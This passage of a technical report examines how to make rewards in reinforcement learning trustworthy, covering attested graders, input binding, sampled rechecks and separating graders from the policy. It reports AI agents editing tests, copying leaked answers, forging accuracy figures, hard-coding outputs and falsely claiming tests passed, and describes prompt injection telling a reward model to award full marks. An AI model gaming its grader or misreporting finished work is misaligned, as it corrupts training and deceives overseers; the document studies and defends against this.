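*PAL*M* describes a newer system that does use a GPU, running on an Intel TDX virtual machine with an NVIDIA H100. It binds together the name of the operation, the verifier's challenge, hashes of the inputs and outputs, and the GPU's own attestation. For a single query to a model, the hashes cover the query, the model's weights and the response. A reward model would fit this pattern, with the rollout as the query and the reward as the response.

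The system also handles datasets that are too large for protected memory. Training software usually reads records from disk in random order. If it hashes the whole file first, the host can change a record between the hash and its use. If it hashes each record as it arrives and chains the results, as a PCR does, the final value depends on the order. *PAL*M* therefore uses a multiset hash, which multiplies the hashes of the records:

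$$M = \prod_i h(d_i \,\|\, i) \bmod q$$

where $d_i$ is record number $i$ and $q$ is a 2,048-bit prime.

Suppose the software uses 97 instead of that prime, and three records hash to 6, 14 and 25. Their product is 2,100, which leaves a remainder of 63 when divided by 97, regardless of the order of the records. If the host drops the second record, the remainder is 53. If it supplies that record twice, the remainder is 9. Including the record's number prevents the host from supplying record 12 when the software asked for record 7.

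The same method could protect a set of graded rollouts, since one short value would reveal an omitted or repeated rollout. The verifier would need to get the correct value from another source, such as the grading log. The product doesn't show when the software used each record. In reinforcement learning, rollouts come from successive versions of the policy, so each record should include its training step.

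#### What the hashing costs

The paper's abstract gives the overhead as under 11% for common operations, but its detailed results include 11.24% for one benchmark evaluation and 11.39% for a chat session of 50 prompts. These percentages are shares of the total time, including the overhead. Relative to the original time, the chat session took nearly 13% longer, going from 227 to 256 seconds. All the figures compare *PAL*M* with an ordinary TDX machine, so they exclude the overhead of TDX itself.

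Fine-tuning three models of about 4 to 8 billion parameters slowed by at most 2.27%, because hashing a record takes about 2.5 milliseconds, far less than training on it. A single query slowed much more, from 14.5 to 43.3 seconds for the largest model. Nearly all of the added time went to hashing the inputs, chiefly 15 gigabytes of weights. A grading service should therefore hash the reward model once, when it loads it into protected memory, and reuse that hash for thousands of rewards.

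#### What the proof covers

The researchers used Tamarin, a program that checks security protocols, to prove that an attacker who controls the host can't forge or replay the evidence, or change an operation's inputs without being detected. The proof covers a model of the protocol, so it doesn't show that the Python code implementing the protocol is free of bugs.

The proof explicitly excludes side channels, physical attacks and denial of service (and therefore withheld rewards). It treats the virtual machine and its GPU as one trusted unit, so it doesn't cover the host reassigning the GPU. The researchers leave training on several machines to future work, although that is how developers train their largest models.

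### A scoring model with a secret rubric

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes input binding for a language model that scores research proposals. This setting closely resembles that of an attested reward model because the applicant wants a high score, could exploit the model's weaknesses if they knew them, and writes the text the model reads.

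For each proposal, the TEE signs a bundle that includes hashes of the original file, a cleaned-up version, the full input with its instructions and rubric, and the output. The bundle also contains a measurement of the model and rubric, a timestamp and the output itself. The agency publishes a signed list of approved hashes in advance, so it can't later change which rubric was official. Bicakci would prefer an independent body to keep this list.

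Hashing both the original and the cleaned-up version is a good idea for rewards too, because other software may shorten or reformat a raw rollout before the reward model receives it. If the bundle contained only the hash of the model's input, an auditor couldn't tell whether that software had cut a passage that would have lowered the score. With both hashes, the auditor can repeat the cleaning on the raw rollout and check that the result matches the hash of the model's input. This check is necessary in Bicakci's design because the cleaning happens outside the TEE.

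The paper proposes a design but reports no measurements of it, and the design has the repeated-grading problem. The bundle is logged only after it leaves the TEE, so an operator could score a proposal several times and log only the preferred result. None of the paper's six listed threats covers this.

### From signed rewards to the optimizer

The optimizer is the part of the training software that changes the weights. If it accepts unsigned rewards, signatures offer no protection, because an intruder can write an unsigned reward of 1 into the buffer. The same is true if the software checks signatures but only prints a warning when one fails.

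The INTELLECT-2 run checked rollouts more strictly than rewards. Its workers generated rollouts and ran the tests on their own machines. With each answer, they supplied a compact fingerprint of the model's internal calculations, which a validator could check up to 100 times faster than the worker produced the answer. *TOPLOC* (2025), which introduced the method, reports that it detected changes to the model, prompt or numerical precision with 100% accuracy and no false positives. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) describes a similar check that rollouts come from the current version of the policy. But the only stated check on rewards and advantages in INTELLECT-2 was that they fell within set bounds, so a worker that changed a reward from 0 to 1 would have passed.

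A training system that relies on signed rewards should do four things before each update:

1. Check each report's signature, launch digest and nonce.
2. Recompute the bound hash from the exact text on which it is about to train.
3. Confirm that every rollout on the original list has one reward or an accepted reason for having none.
4. Calculate the advantages itself from the signed rewards.

The fourth step depends on how the attempts are grouped. Suppose the policy makes 16 attempts at the date parser, in two groups of eight with two successes each. All four successes should have an advantage of +1.73. One of them contains a backdoor that the tests don't detect. If an insider rearranges the groups to put the backdoored success with seven failures, its advantage rises to +2.65, while the three clean successes in the other group fall to +1.29. All 16 rewards are still genuine and their signatures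 still verify. The hash should therefore include a group number that the training software assigned before grading.

### Attesting the update

An administrator of the training machine could simply remove these checks, so that machine needs evidence of its own. It can bind each weight update in the same way as the grader binds a reward:

$$\text{update}_t = \mathrm{Sign}\big(k';\; T,\; H(\theta_t, B_t, \theta_{t+1}),\; n_t\big)$$

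where $k'$ is the training machine's signing key, $T$ is the hash of the training program, $\theta_t$ and $\theta_{t+1}$ are the weights before and after the update, $B_t$ is the batch of rollouts with their signed rewards, and $n_t$ is a nonce. The new weights in one record must be the old weights in the next. An auditor can follow the chain from the starting model to the released one, and from any update back to the reports of the graders.

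Guo and colleagues built a chain like this for federated learning, in which several organisations train one model without pooling their data. Each step produces a signed record with hashes of its code, inputs and outputs. The auditor joins two records if an output of one matches an input of the other. If someone changes data between two steps, the hashes no longer match and the auditor can't join the records. The remaining records still join if someone leaves out an organisation's contribution, but the graph they form has the wrong shape. In reinforcement learning, the right shape depends on which rollouts the pipeline could legitimately drop, so the auditor also needs the log of gradings.

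The system reduced training throughput by less than 12%. Guo and colleagues' full design needs changes to AMD's firmware, so the prototype used a virtual TPM instead, which is slightly less secure.

### Recording the training and rechecking parts of it

Running the whole training job in TEEs is practical on one machine with eight confidential GPUs, but harder on the large clusters that developers use for their biggest models. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AFTUNE, a system that instead trains on ordinary hardware and checks parts of the work afterwards. It is meant for customers who pay a cloud provider to fine-tune a model.

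AFTUNE divides training into blocks, each covering a few layers of the network for a few steps. During training, the provider saves the values that pass between blocks and sends their hashes to the customer. This commits the provider to those values, since changing them later would cause a mismatch. After training, the customer picks some blocks. For each one, a TEE loads the saved values, checks their hashes, repeats the calculation and compares the results. No TEE has to hold the whole model, and several can work in parallel.

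For two language models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, the recording made training 11% to 36% slower. Rechecking one block took between 21 and 122 seconds. Jin and colleagues compare this with training a small vision model entirely inside a TEE, which had a 3,000% overhead. That TEE presumably had no GPU, so the comparison is less favorable to AFTUNE than it looks. The protected eight-GPU training steps described earlier mostly took only 10% to 13% longer. AFTUNE's advantage is that it works on hardware with no confidential mode.

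*Training Witnesses* describes a lighter version of the same idea. The system adds a signed entry to an append-only chain for every weight update and replays about 1% of the updates. Each entry contains a compressed fingerprint of the weights, designed so that an attacker who tampered with the weights would have to change a great many of them at once to keep the fingerprint the same. For a model with 2 billion parameters, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. In tests, the system detected added, removed and substituted training data at the rates theory predicted. Its practical version signs the chain with an obfuscated program instead of a TEE. A developer with full control of the machine has a better chance of defeating that program than of extracting a key from a processor.

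### What sampling misses

If a customer rechecks a fraction $\pi$ of the blocks and an attacker has tampered with $k$ of them, the chance of detection is about

$$1 - (1 - \pi)^k.$$

The result depends heavily on $k$, as Jin and colleagues' figures for the 8-billion-parameter model show.

| Tampering | Blocks rechecked | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Provider skips half the steps | 5%, at random | 99.3% |
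| Provider poisons 10% of the data | 20%, at random | 35.9% |
| Provider poisons 10% of the data | 10%, all of them input blocks | 97.8% |
| Provider alters 10% of the weights in one step | 50%, at random | 50.0% |

The last attack touches a single block, so the chance of catching it is simply the fraction that the customer rechecks.

A false reward most resembles poisoned data, because it affects only the blocks where the training software uses the reward. Suppose an insider falsifies rewards in 20 steps, and an auditor rechecks 10% of the blocks that use rewards. If the 20 steps fall in 20 different blocks, the chance of detection is 88%. If the steps are consecutive and each block covers 16, they fit into two blocks and the chance drops to 19%.

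Checking a signature and a hash takes milliseconds, so a small program in a TEE could check every reward, rather than a sample, and calculate every advantage. Only the compute-heavy arithmetic would then need to be checked by sampling.

AFTUNE would need signed rewards to cover reinforcement learning. In its intended use, the customer supplies the training data and hashes it in advance, so any later change causes a mismatch. In reinforcement learning, the policy produces the data during training, so the customer can't hash it in advance. Without signed rewards, a provider could train correctly on false rewards and still pass every recheck.

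#### Tampering within the margin of error

Different hardware gives slightly different results for the same calculation, so AFTUNE has to accept small discrepancies. Jin and colleagues tested whether an attacker could hide harmful changes within that margin. In their tests on weights, harmful changes were orders of magnitude larger than the normal error. But when they rechecked a model's answers at the common 16-bit precision, some harmful changes to its internal values were about as small as the normal error. They recommend at least 32-bit precision for such checks. This applies to reward models, whose scores are also model outputs, especially when a small change decides which of two rollouts scores higher.

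#### When to choose the sample

The provider must not know which blocks the customer will recheck, so Jin and colleagues advise rechecking only after training has finished. Checks during training can reveal a pattern that the provider learns to avoid. But a developer looking for an intruder would much rather find a false reward on the second day than after another month of training. Frequent random checks during the run, followed by a fresh sample at the end, seem a reasonable compromise.

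Jin and colleagues also argue that even modest sampling deters cheating, because one detection permanently destroys trust in the provider. The argument is persuasive for a cloud company with many customers, but weaker for an insider who plans to leave or for anyone who needs to succeed only once.

The saved values also take up a lot of space. AFTUNE stored between 131 and 304 gigabytes for every 2,048 training samples on the two language models. Even at the lower rate, a million rollouts would need about 64 terabytes, and long agent rollouts could need much more. The developer has to keep all the saved values until the auditor has chosen a sample. If the values for a chosen block are missing, the auditor should count it as a failed check, since otherwise a dishonest developer could delete the values for any block it didn't want recomputed.

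## Why approved code can still return a wrong reward

Suppose the training software receives a reward of 1 for an attempt at the date parser, along with an attestation report that passes every check. The signature traces back to the chip maker, the launch digest is on the approved list, the nonce is fresh, and the bound hash matches the rollout and the reward. The parser could still be broken. Concluding from the report that the reward is right requires five premises, and the report supports some much better than others.

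| Premise | What a valid report contributes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The machine loaded the approved program | Direct evidence, in the launch digest | Whether the hardware and the verifier are sound |
| That program stayed in control while it ran | Evidence that a TEE kept the host out of its memory | Whether an input exploited a bug |
| The measurements covered everything that affects the output | A hash of whatever the image's designers included | Whether they left something out |
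| The program computes what its reviewers intended | The identity of the program, so that people can test it | Whether it judges well |
| Its inputs were true | With input binding, hashes of the inputs | Whether the inputs describe what happened |

Attestation gives strong evidence that the machine loaded the approved program, but only if the verifier checks it carefully. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes a flaw in WhatsApp's system for running AI features on private messages inside TEEs. The client software accepted the patch level that the processor's firmware reported about itself instead of checking it against the signed value in AMD's certificate. Old, compromised firmware could therefore have passed as patched. Meta fixed this before launch.

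### Control after launch

The launch digest describes the grader before it has read any rollouts, so it does not change if a malformed input later corrupts the grader's memory. The TEE prevents the host from writing to that memory, but the grader still has to accept inputs from outside. In a buffer overflow, a program copies an input into a space that is too small for it, and the excess overwrites neighbouring memory. Whoever wrote the input can then set the reward if that memory holds the number of tests passed, or take over the program if it holds the address of the next instruction.

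The 25-line textbook grader itself is unlikely to have such a bug, because Python checks the bounds of its own data. But the Python interpreter and the libraries that run reward models contain a lot of code in languages that don't check bounds.

Control-flow attestation can detect a takeover by checking whether a program followed a permitted path through its own code. *HPCCFA* (2026) does this by reading the processor's performance counters each time control enters or leaves an enclave. The method never rejects a valid path, but its detection rate was low for long and complex sequences. A Python interpreter running 20 tests produces such a sequence. An attacker who changes only the number of tests passed may not alter the path.

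Huang, Kao and colleagues, in *EXIA*, which they presented at the NDSS security conference in 2026, check the inputs instead. They start from the observation that these attacks all begin with a write that the user did not expect. Their system hashes everything that enters the enclave, using much the same rule as a PCR:

$$\mathrm{EIM}_i = H(\mathrm{EIM}_{i-1} \,\|\, H(e_i))$$

where $e_i$ is input number $i$ and EIM stands for external-input measurement. On AMD SEV-SNP, it works as follows.

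1. The host passes an input to a small recorder, which runs at the highest privilege level inside the virtual machine.
2. The recorder copies the input into memory that the host and the guest's operating system cannot change, hashes the copy and extends the running hash.
3. The recorder sets a flag that marks the input as fresh.
4. The application checks the flag, reads the input and clears both. If it finds no flag, it stops.
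5. The verifier calculates the same chain from the inputs it meant to send and compares the results.

The recorder hashes each input before the application reads it, so the first malicious input enters the record before it can do any harm. A hijacked application can't remove that entry because it can't access the recorder's memory. *Extending Layered Attestation into ARM Application Run-Times* (2026) has a similar aim on ARM processors, with the measuring code and its records kept in a protected part of the application's memory.

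EXIA added 0.47% to the time needed to train a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on a public file of Shakespeare's text. The test ran on Penglai, a research TEE for RISC-V processors, in an emulator rather than on a physical chip. It was also a favourable case, because training does a lot of arithmetic for each kilobyte of text.

On real AMD hardware, hashing took 1.51 milliseconds per 4-kilobyte page. At that rate, hashing a one-megabyte repository would take about 0.4 seconds, which is negligible next to 36 seconds of grading. A 16-gigabyte reward model would take more than an hour and a half, so its weights would have to be part of the measured image or be hashed by a faster routine. A faster routine should be possible, since the IBM system of 2004 hashed files about 30 times as fast.

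The textbook grader would probably not run under EXIA without changes. The AMD prototype supports a short list of requests to the operating system, such as opening and reading files, and the application halts if it makes any other request. The list does not include starting another program, which the textbook grader does when it starts a separate testing tool. A reward model would be a better fit, although all of the EXIA tests ran on ordinary processors.

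#### When the policy writes the inputs

The verifier has to know every input, so Huang and colleagues limit EXIA to cases where the data are public, like the Shakespeare file, or where the person who sends the private inputs also checks the result. In reinforcement learning every rollout is new, so nobody can publish the correct hash in advance.

The training software can calculate the expected hash after each attempt, as the user of a private service would, because it already keeps its own copy of each rollout for the weight update. An auditor working months later would need the stored rollouts and the order in which each grader received them.

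A more serious problem is that in reinforcement learning the policy writes the inputs. Huang and colleagues prove that the application ends in a trusted state if the launch measurement and the input hash both match values that the user derives from "benign inputs". In their examples, the user writes or chooses the inputs and has no reason to attack the program.

Suppose a policy writes a rollout containing a file name so long that it overflows a buffer in the grader and sets the number of passed tests to 20. The training software's copy of the rollout contains the same file name, so the hashes match and the reward is 1. EXIA protects the grader from its host, because the hashes would have differed if an intruder there had added the file name, but it does not protect the grader from the policy.

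#### Faults that training reinforces

Huang and colleagues do not claim to prevent bugs that legitimate inputs trigger, which they class as reliability problems, not security problems. That makes sense for a database, where a user whose query crashes the program loses only their own answer and will avoid sending that query again.

Suppose one rollout in 10,000 accidentally triggers a grader bug that returns a reward of 1. The first 100,000 rollouts of a training run would then include about ten such accidents. On a hard task where the other seven attempts in a group of eight fail, the accidental success gets the largest advantage possible for a group of that size. Training then makes whatever triggered the bug more likely, so a rare fault can become common. Any grader fault that the policy can trigger should therefore count as a security problem.

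A grader crash can distort training. If the training software drops rollouts that crash the grader, a failing attempt that causes a crash goes unpenalized. Scoring every crash as 0 would prevent this, but a hostile host could then turn successes into failures by crashing the grader. As with timeouts, regrading on a different machine helps, because if the crash happens again there, the rollout probably caused it.

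After somebody finds such a bug, the developer could run the stored rollouts through a corrected grader to see which rewards change. EXIA's input hashes would confirm that these were the rollouts the original grader received.

An input can also take control of a reward model without any fault in memory. In a prompt injection, for example, a rollout might contain a sentence telling the model to award full marks. Bicakci considers the same attack on grant evaluation, where an applicant could hide instructions in white text or in a document's metadata. The proposed defence removes hidden text and logs anything suspicious, but Bicakci accepts that no such filter can be complete. If an injection succeeds, the launch digest and the input hash would both still be correct, because the approved weights have processed the expected input.

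### Parts that nobody measured

The WhatsApp audit found 28 issues, eight of high severity. In one, the system loaded configuration files after taking its measurement. An insider could have used a setting in those files to make the system load malicious code, and the attestation would still have passed. In another, the host could supply false descriptions of the machine's hardware to give fake devices access to protected memory. Meta now restricts the settings and verifies the hardware descriptions during boot.

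Trail of Bits expects other systems to repeat these mistakes, and concludes that a TEE should either measure each piece of data it loads or treat it as potentially hostile. A reviewer who applied this rule to the date-parser grader would have to trace everything that could change a test result. The time limit and the list of tests are obvious, but the machine's time zone is easier to miss and can also change whether a test passes.

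Some of what affects a result may not be on the attested machine. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) built a system that illustrates this, described in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*. People who use another developer's AI agent can't tell whether the developer runs the advertised guardrail, a program that checks the agent's messages for unsafe or false content. The researchers put the agent and an open-source guardrail inside an Amazon Nitro enclave. A measured program intercepts everything the agent reads and writes, and an attestation report can accompany each response.

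The researchers then simulated three kinds of tampering, and verification caught every case.

| Tampering | Cases detected | What gave it away |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a line of the guardrail's code | 10 of 10 | The measurement |
| Changing a byte of the attestation report | 100 of 100 | The signature |
| Changing the agent's response | 100 of 100 | The hash of the response |

A perfect score is expected here, since hashes and signatures are designed to catch these changes. The guardrail and the agent's responses took 25% to 38% longer inside the enclave than outside it, and each report took about a tenth of a second.

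The guardrail for unsafe content used the classifier Llama Guard 3, which ran on an outside company's computers. The measured code determines which service it calls, and an encrypted connection can help confirm that the right service answered. But the attestation report does not identify the weights that produced the answer. The researchers leave the verifier to decide whether to trust outside services.

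A grader that sends rollouts to an outside model has the same weakness. If the provider updated that model halfway through a training run, a different model would score every later rollout, but the launch digest would stay the same. Input binding would not reveal the update either, unless the provider supplied an attested hash of the model's weights.

The agent was also unmeasured, because the enclave loads it after taking the measurement so that its developer can keep it secret. Jin and colleagues warn that if the measured program has a vulnerability, the agent might run commands inside the enclave and bypass the guardrail. They suggest letting developers supply only prompts, which can't execute. A grader for coding tasks can't adopt this restriction, because it has to run the policy's program, which is unmeasured.

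### Graders that work as approved and still misjudge

On unsafe messages, the classifier behind the guardrail had an F1 score of 0.56. F1 combines two measures. Precision is the share of flagged messages that really were unsafe, here 0.59, and recall is the share of unsafe messages that the classifier flagged, here 0.54:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.59 \times 0.54}{0.59 + 0.54} \approx 0.56$$

The classifier missed 46 of every 100 unsafe messages, and about four in ten of its alarms were false. A second guardrail, which checked facts by searching the web, scored 0.76 at recognising false claims. A user with a valid report would know that the guardrail code had run, but could not trust its verdict much. Jin and colleagues say that nobody should interpret or advertise proof of a guardrail as proof of safety.

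They also point out that users can check the guardrail's measurement only if its code is public, and public code lets a malicious developer practise against the guardrail until an unsafe response gets through. Bicakci would keep the scoring model and its rubric secret for this reason. Secrecy should work fairly well against grant applicants, who see only a few decisions. It is a much weaker defence against a policy that receives a score after every attempt, perhaps a million times in one run, because the policy can learn which answers score well without reading the reward model's weights.

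Current language models make many mistakes as graders, and attestation would not reduce them. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested several models on 292 attempts by web agents, 32% of which human experts had labelled as successes. A small model built for such decisions recognised 88% of the successes, but about a third of the attempts it passed had failed. The general-purpose models were stricter. Between 11% and 23% of the attempts they passed had failed, but they missed between 35% and 65% of the successes.

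In reinforcement learning, a wrongly failed fix can get a negative advantage, and training then discourages correct work. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) understates this harm. It argues that false passes are much worse than false failures because they can select a bad policy during training, while false failures only lead to a retry or a discarded sample.

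Reviewers can at least measure a grader's error rates on labelled rollouts and publish them with its approved hash. A verifier would then know which grader ran and how often it was wrong on those rollouts. However, the share of false passes is likely to rise during training, because training favours whatever the grader overrates, so reviewers would need to repeat the test during the run with fresh rollouts.

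### A signed photograph of a photograph

Even a perfect grader returns a wrong reward if its inputs are false. The same limitation applies to cameras that sign each picture as they take it, using a key that stays in the hardware. If somebody points one at a printed photograph of a flood, the camera will still sign the picture, and the signature will verify even though there was no flood.

The signature can show which camera produced the file and when, and that nobody has changed the file since. A newspaper could use it to reject an edited copy. But C2PA (2025), the industry coalition behind the main standard for these signatures, doesn't claim that they establish truth. It states that its credentials show only whether the information about a file's history is well formed, untampered and from a trusted signer. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) likewise note in *Media Integrity and Authentication*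 that trust in the content depends on how far the viewer trusts the signer.

Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* acknowledges that a signature alone can't show whether a camera photographed a real subject or a picture on a monitor. Sony's cameras therefore also record depth, which should expose a flat print or screen, but a staged scene made of solid objects would presumably still pass.

A signing device can also accept material produced elsewhere. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) describes how Adam Horshack, a Nikon user, exploited a mode that combines two exposures. He combined a file on the memory card, which came from a camera without signing, with a black frame taken with the lens cap on. The camera signed the result, and an official checking tool accepted it. Horshack later used the same method to get a valid signature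 on an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025).

Even signed claims about origin, time and later changes are reliable only if the system is carefully designed. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, found that an attacker could replace a C2PA timestamp without detection because the signed data didn't refer to it. On one phone, an attacker could also change the recorded location, which the signature didn't cover. After Nikon revoked the certificate of the camera that had signed an AI image, one checking tool still reported the signature as valid. A developer that signs rollouts should therefore include the time and every other field in the signed data, and reject signatures from revoked keys.

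### A false account of finished work

A reward model that reads an agent's account of its work is much like someone looking at the signed photograph. Suppose the date-parser task had no hidden tests, and a reward model scored the transcript instead. The policy writes in its last message that it fixed the parser and that all tests pass, but it never ran them.

The sandbox could sign the transcript. This would establish that the policy wrote the message in that sandbox, at that time, and that nobody edited it afterwards, including on its way to the grader. But the message would still be false.

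Agents sometimes claim to have finished tasks that they haven't, and graders often accept these claims. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studies cases where the environment's record contradicts such a claim. Language models acting as judges failed systematically on these cases, but a simple classifier trained for the purpose worked well enough. *OSReward* (2026), which tests reward models for agents that operate computers, includes a case where the grader gave more weight to the agent's narration than to the evidence in the terminal. The command that the task required never appeared there.

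Signing helps more if the record separates what the policy wrote from what the sandbox logged. The log can include each command the sandbox ran, its output and its exit code. A grader can then look for a test run in the log and ignore the policy's claim that one took place, which is easier to fake. The log can confirm that a program printed "20 passed", but if the policy wrote that program, the output may not be evidence that any tests passed.

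The input is easier to verify when a grader inspects the result directly. The original date-parser grader reads the final repository itself rather than a description of it, so its input only has to be an authentic copy. Hashes and signatures can establish this, provided the sandbox that signs the copy is sound.

Checking the final state is enough only if the final state is all that matters. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* cites an analysis in which 27% to 78% of the reported successes on an agent benchmark involved violations of the required procedure. To judge how the agent behaved, a grader also needs a record of the agent's actions. Evidence of a result outside the sandbox has to come from the system where the result occurs. For a refund, that is the payment system, because the sandbox can confirm only that the agent sent the request.

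## Keeping the grader out of reach of the model being trained

A policy that falsely reports a passing test run has not tampered with the grader. Policies also edit tests, look up answers and find outputs that score well without doing the task.

Most of the protection against a model tampering with its grader needs no special hardware. The developer can run the grader on a separate machine from the policy, share no files between them, and add the tests only after the policy has stopped. Attestation mainly helps an outsider, such as an auditor, confirm that the developer did so.

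### How often models interfere with grading

Cheats are hard to count from test results, because a program can pass whether or not it cheats. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided this problem in *ImpossibleBench* by altering the tests of existing coding tasks to contradict the written instructions. In the date parser example, the instructions would ask for day-first dates while test 14 expected month-first ones. The agents could read and edit the tests, but the researchers told them to leave the tests alone and to prioritize the instructions. A program that followed the instructions would fail the altered tests, so the researchers could count cheats by counting passes.

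GPT-5 passed 76% of tasks from real software repositories with one wrong expected value, but only 2.9% of short programming puzzles altered in the same way. On puzzles with two contradictory tests, its pass rate fell from 92% under a loose prompt to 1% under one that told it to stop and report flawed tests. A prompt is probably a weaker defence during training, because training would reinforce any attempt that ignored the prompt and scored well.

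Impossible tasks show what models do when cheating is the only way to pass. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave three coding agents 154 hard problems. Each agent could edit the testing script and most of the tests, but the researchers held back up to ten tests per problem. On the 145 problems with sound tests, OpenAI's Codex hard-coded expected answers in 0.7% of cases, Anthropic's Claude Code in 2.1% and Google's Gemini CLI in none. On the other nine, whose tests rejected valid solutions or broke the problem's own rules, Codex did so four times, Claude Code three times and Gemini CLI twice. Besides adding noise to a training run, a faulty test may therefore give the policy practice in cheating.

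In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models longer tasks, such as searching logs or training a small model, that offered both an honest solution and shortcuts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 took no shortcuts, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero had a shortcut rate of 13.9%. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model but learned mainly from worked examples, had a rate of 0.6%. This suggests that reinforcement learning makes shortcuts more likely, although the two models' training also differed in other ways.

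Every model's shortcut rate rose on harder versions of the same jobs, reaching 1.8% and 1.2% for the two Claude models and 22.3% for R1-Zero. Small gaps between models mean little, because some of the rates for individual task types are lower than one shortcut would produce in samples of the size Thaman describes.

All three studies tested finished models, and the makers have since replaced several of them. CATCH, a 2026 testbed, covers training itself. According to Ghosh, it labels cheating during reinforcement learning on coding tasks by comparing a vulnerable grader's results with an independent audit.

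In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) describe in detail how their company, General Reasoning, trained a 120-billion-parameter model in 147 environments, each a set of tasks with its own grader. Every one to three days, the researchers searched 10,000 to 100,000 rollouts for warning signs, such as the model reading grading files or a cluster of rollouts with exactly the same score. They merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories. Many of these fixed crashes or broken tasks, but the audits also found several kinds of cheating that code review had missed.

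### Four kinds of interference

The cheating in these studies falls into four kinds. Separation and attestation work very differently against each.

| What the policy does | Does separating the grader stop it? | Does attesting the grader stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the grader | Yes, if nothing that the policy can edit takes part in grading | Rarely, because the launch digest predates the edit |
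| Reads the answers | Yes, for every route that the developer closes | No, because reading leaves the measured code unchanged |
| Forges the evidence | Only if the grader collects its own evidence | No, because the approved grader accepts the forgery |
| Satisfies the grader as written without doing the task | No | No |

#### Changing the grader

On one set of impossible repository tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder did more than 79% of their cheating by editing the tests. A model can also cheat less obviously by altering something the grader relies on. Zarov and colleagues found a test runner that read the reward back from a file the agent could write to.

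If the grader shares a machine with the policy, the launch digest won't show that a test was edited, and IMA will record the edit only under a custom rule. Keeping the original tests on another machine and grading with those is simpler, and edits on the policy's machine then don't affect the grade.

#### Reading the answers

In one of Thaman's log-searching tasks, OpenAI's o3 found a folder of the grader's data and copied the answers from it. This took two steps, while the honest solution took roughly eight. The answers were correct, so a grader that checked only the output would have given full marks.

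Leaked answers were the most common problem in the Avalon-M1 environments. In sixty environments, feedback, error messages or other data returned to the agent contained part of the reference answer. In 519 of the 2,698 tasks in one coding collection, the finished solution was still in the repository's version history.

When the researchers blocked one way of getting the solution, the policy often used another. After they removed later versions from the history of one set of repositories, an audit found that 24 of 66 attempts had fetched the repository or the official fix from the internet. Those attempts earned an average reward of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the rest. The researchers then added network rules that can block individual addresses, since many tasks need some internet access to install software.

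Network rules cannot remove what the policy learned before the run. In an environment that used past cricket matches, the policy's bets won 61.8% of the time, while the market's odds implied a win rate of 57.5%. Zarov and colleagues consider this consistent with the results having been in the model's earlier training data.

#### Forging the evidence

In another of Thaman's tasks, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train a small model and report its accuracy. It invented plausible figures and submitted them with an empty model file. The automatic check accepted the submission because it confirmed only that the file existed and the figures were numbers. Skipping required steps in this way was the most common type of shortcut, at 31% of the total.

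Moving that check to another machine would not have helped, because the check would still have received the same invented figures. Thaman's second grader caught the forgery by recomputing the result on hidden data. Separating the grader from the model protects against forgery only when the grader gathers its own evidence.

#### Satisfying the grader as written

One task in the Avalon-M1 run was to write a C compiler. An agent instead built a table of the correct outputs for the public test programs and scored 1,247, while the best honest attempt scored 289. The grader already altered the programs to catch such tables, but it changed only names and spacing, and the table still matched all 518 altered programs. Deeper rewrites made the table miss 98.6% of them. Zarov and colleagues regard generating new test programs for every grading as the only complete fix.

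Simpler strategies worked too. In a task to build a program that runs WebAssembly, a format for code on the web, printing "error" for every input earned 75% of the best honest score, and 53 of 225 attempts ended with exactly that score. The researchers now check that trivial strategies, such as always giving the same answer, earn about zero.

Hidden tests catch some but not all of these programs. On the EvilGenie problems with sound tests, 20.7% of Claude Code's solutions used rough rules that might pass many tests without solving the general problem. Three of these solutions passed both the visible and hidden tests.

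Weak tests are also common in generated tasks. In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) reviewed their collection of tasks for command-line agents with a language model, which classified 76.4% as having tests too weak to enforce a correct solution and 10.9% as giving away the answer. They then used the same model to repair the tasks. A policy trained on the repaired set scored 65.6% on a separate benchmark, compared with 59.8% for one trained on the original set.

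The problem can be worse when the grader is a reward model. In one experiment in *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the policy learned to copy a suggested answer almost every time. The reward model's score rose to 0.959 while the policy's true accuracy fell from a peak of 0.818 to 0.318. Checking 5% of the answers against the truth kept accuracy at about 0.98, almost the same as checking all of them, but only when the training method weighted the checks correctly. Substituting the true scores for the reward model's scores in that 5% of cases left accuracy at 0.320.

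Such checks can protect a training run when neither separation nor attestation does. For the date parser, the developer could have people review a random 5% of the passing fixes, although a hurried reviewer might also miss an incorrect fix that passes the tests.

### How far separation goes

When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests from the agents, successful cheating fell to nearly zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks. Read-only access to the tests restored performance on those tasks and prevented edits, but the agents could still write programs that recognised particular tests. A developer could show the policy some tests and hide the rest, accepting that a few incomplete solutions will pass both sets.

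Thaman tried a package of protections that included stricter checks on each step, protected grading files and less access to other files. The rate of shortcuts fell by 87.7%, from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the models completed almost as many tasks as before (82.8%, down from 83.2%). The most effective single protection, hardening the boundary around the grader, reduced shortcuts by 41.5%.

To fully separate the date parser's grader from the policy, the training software would wait until the policy stops, then copy the policy's changes out of the sandbox. It would apply them to a clean copy of the repository on a new machine, restore the 20 original tests, and delete the machine after grading. The policy's program still has to run during the tests, so it needs its own sandbox that doesn't contain the expected answers.

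#### Hidden tests in the TMax protocol

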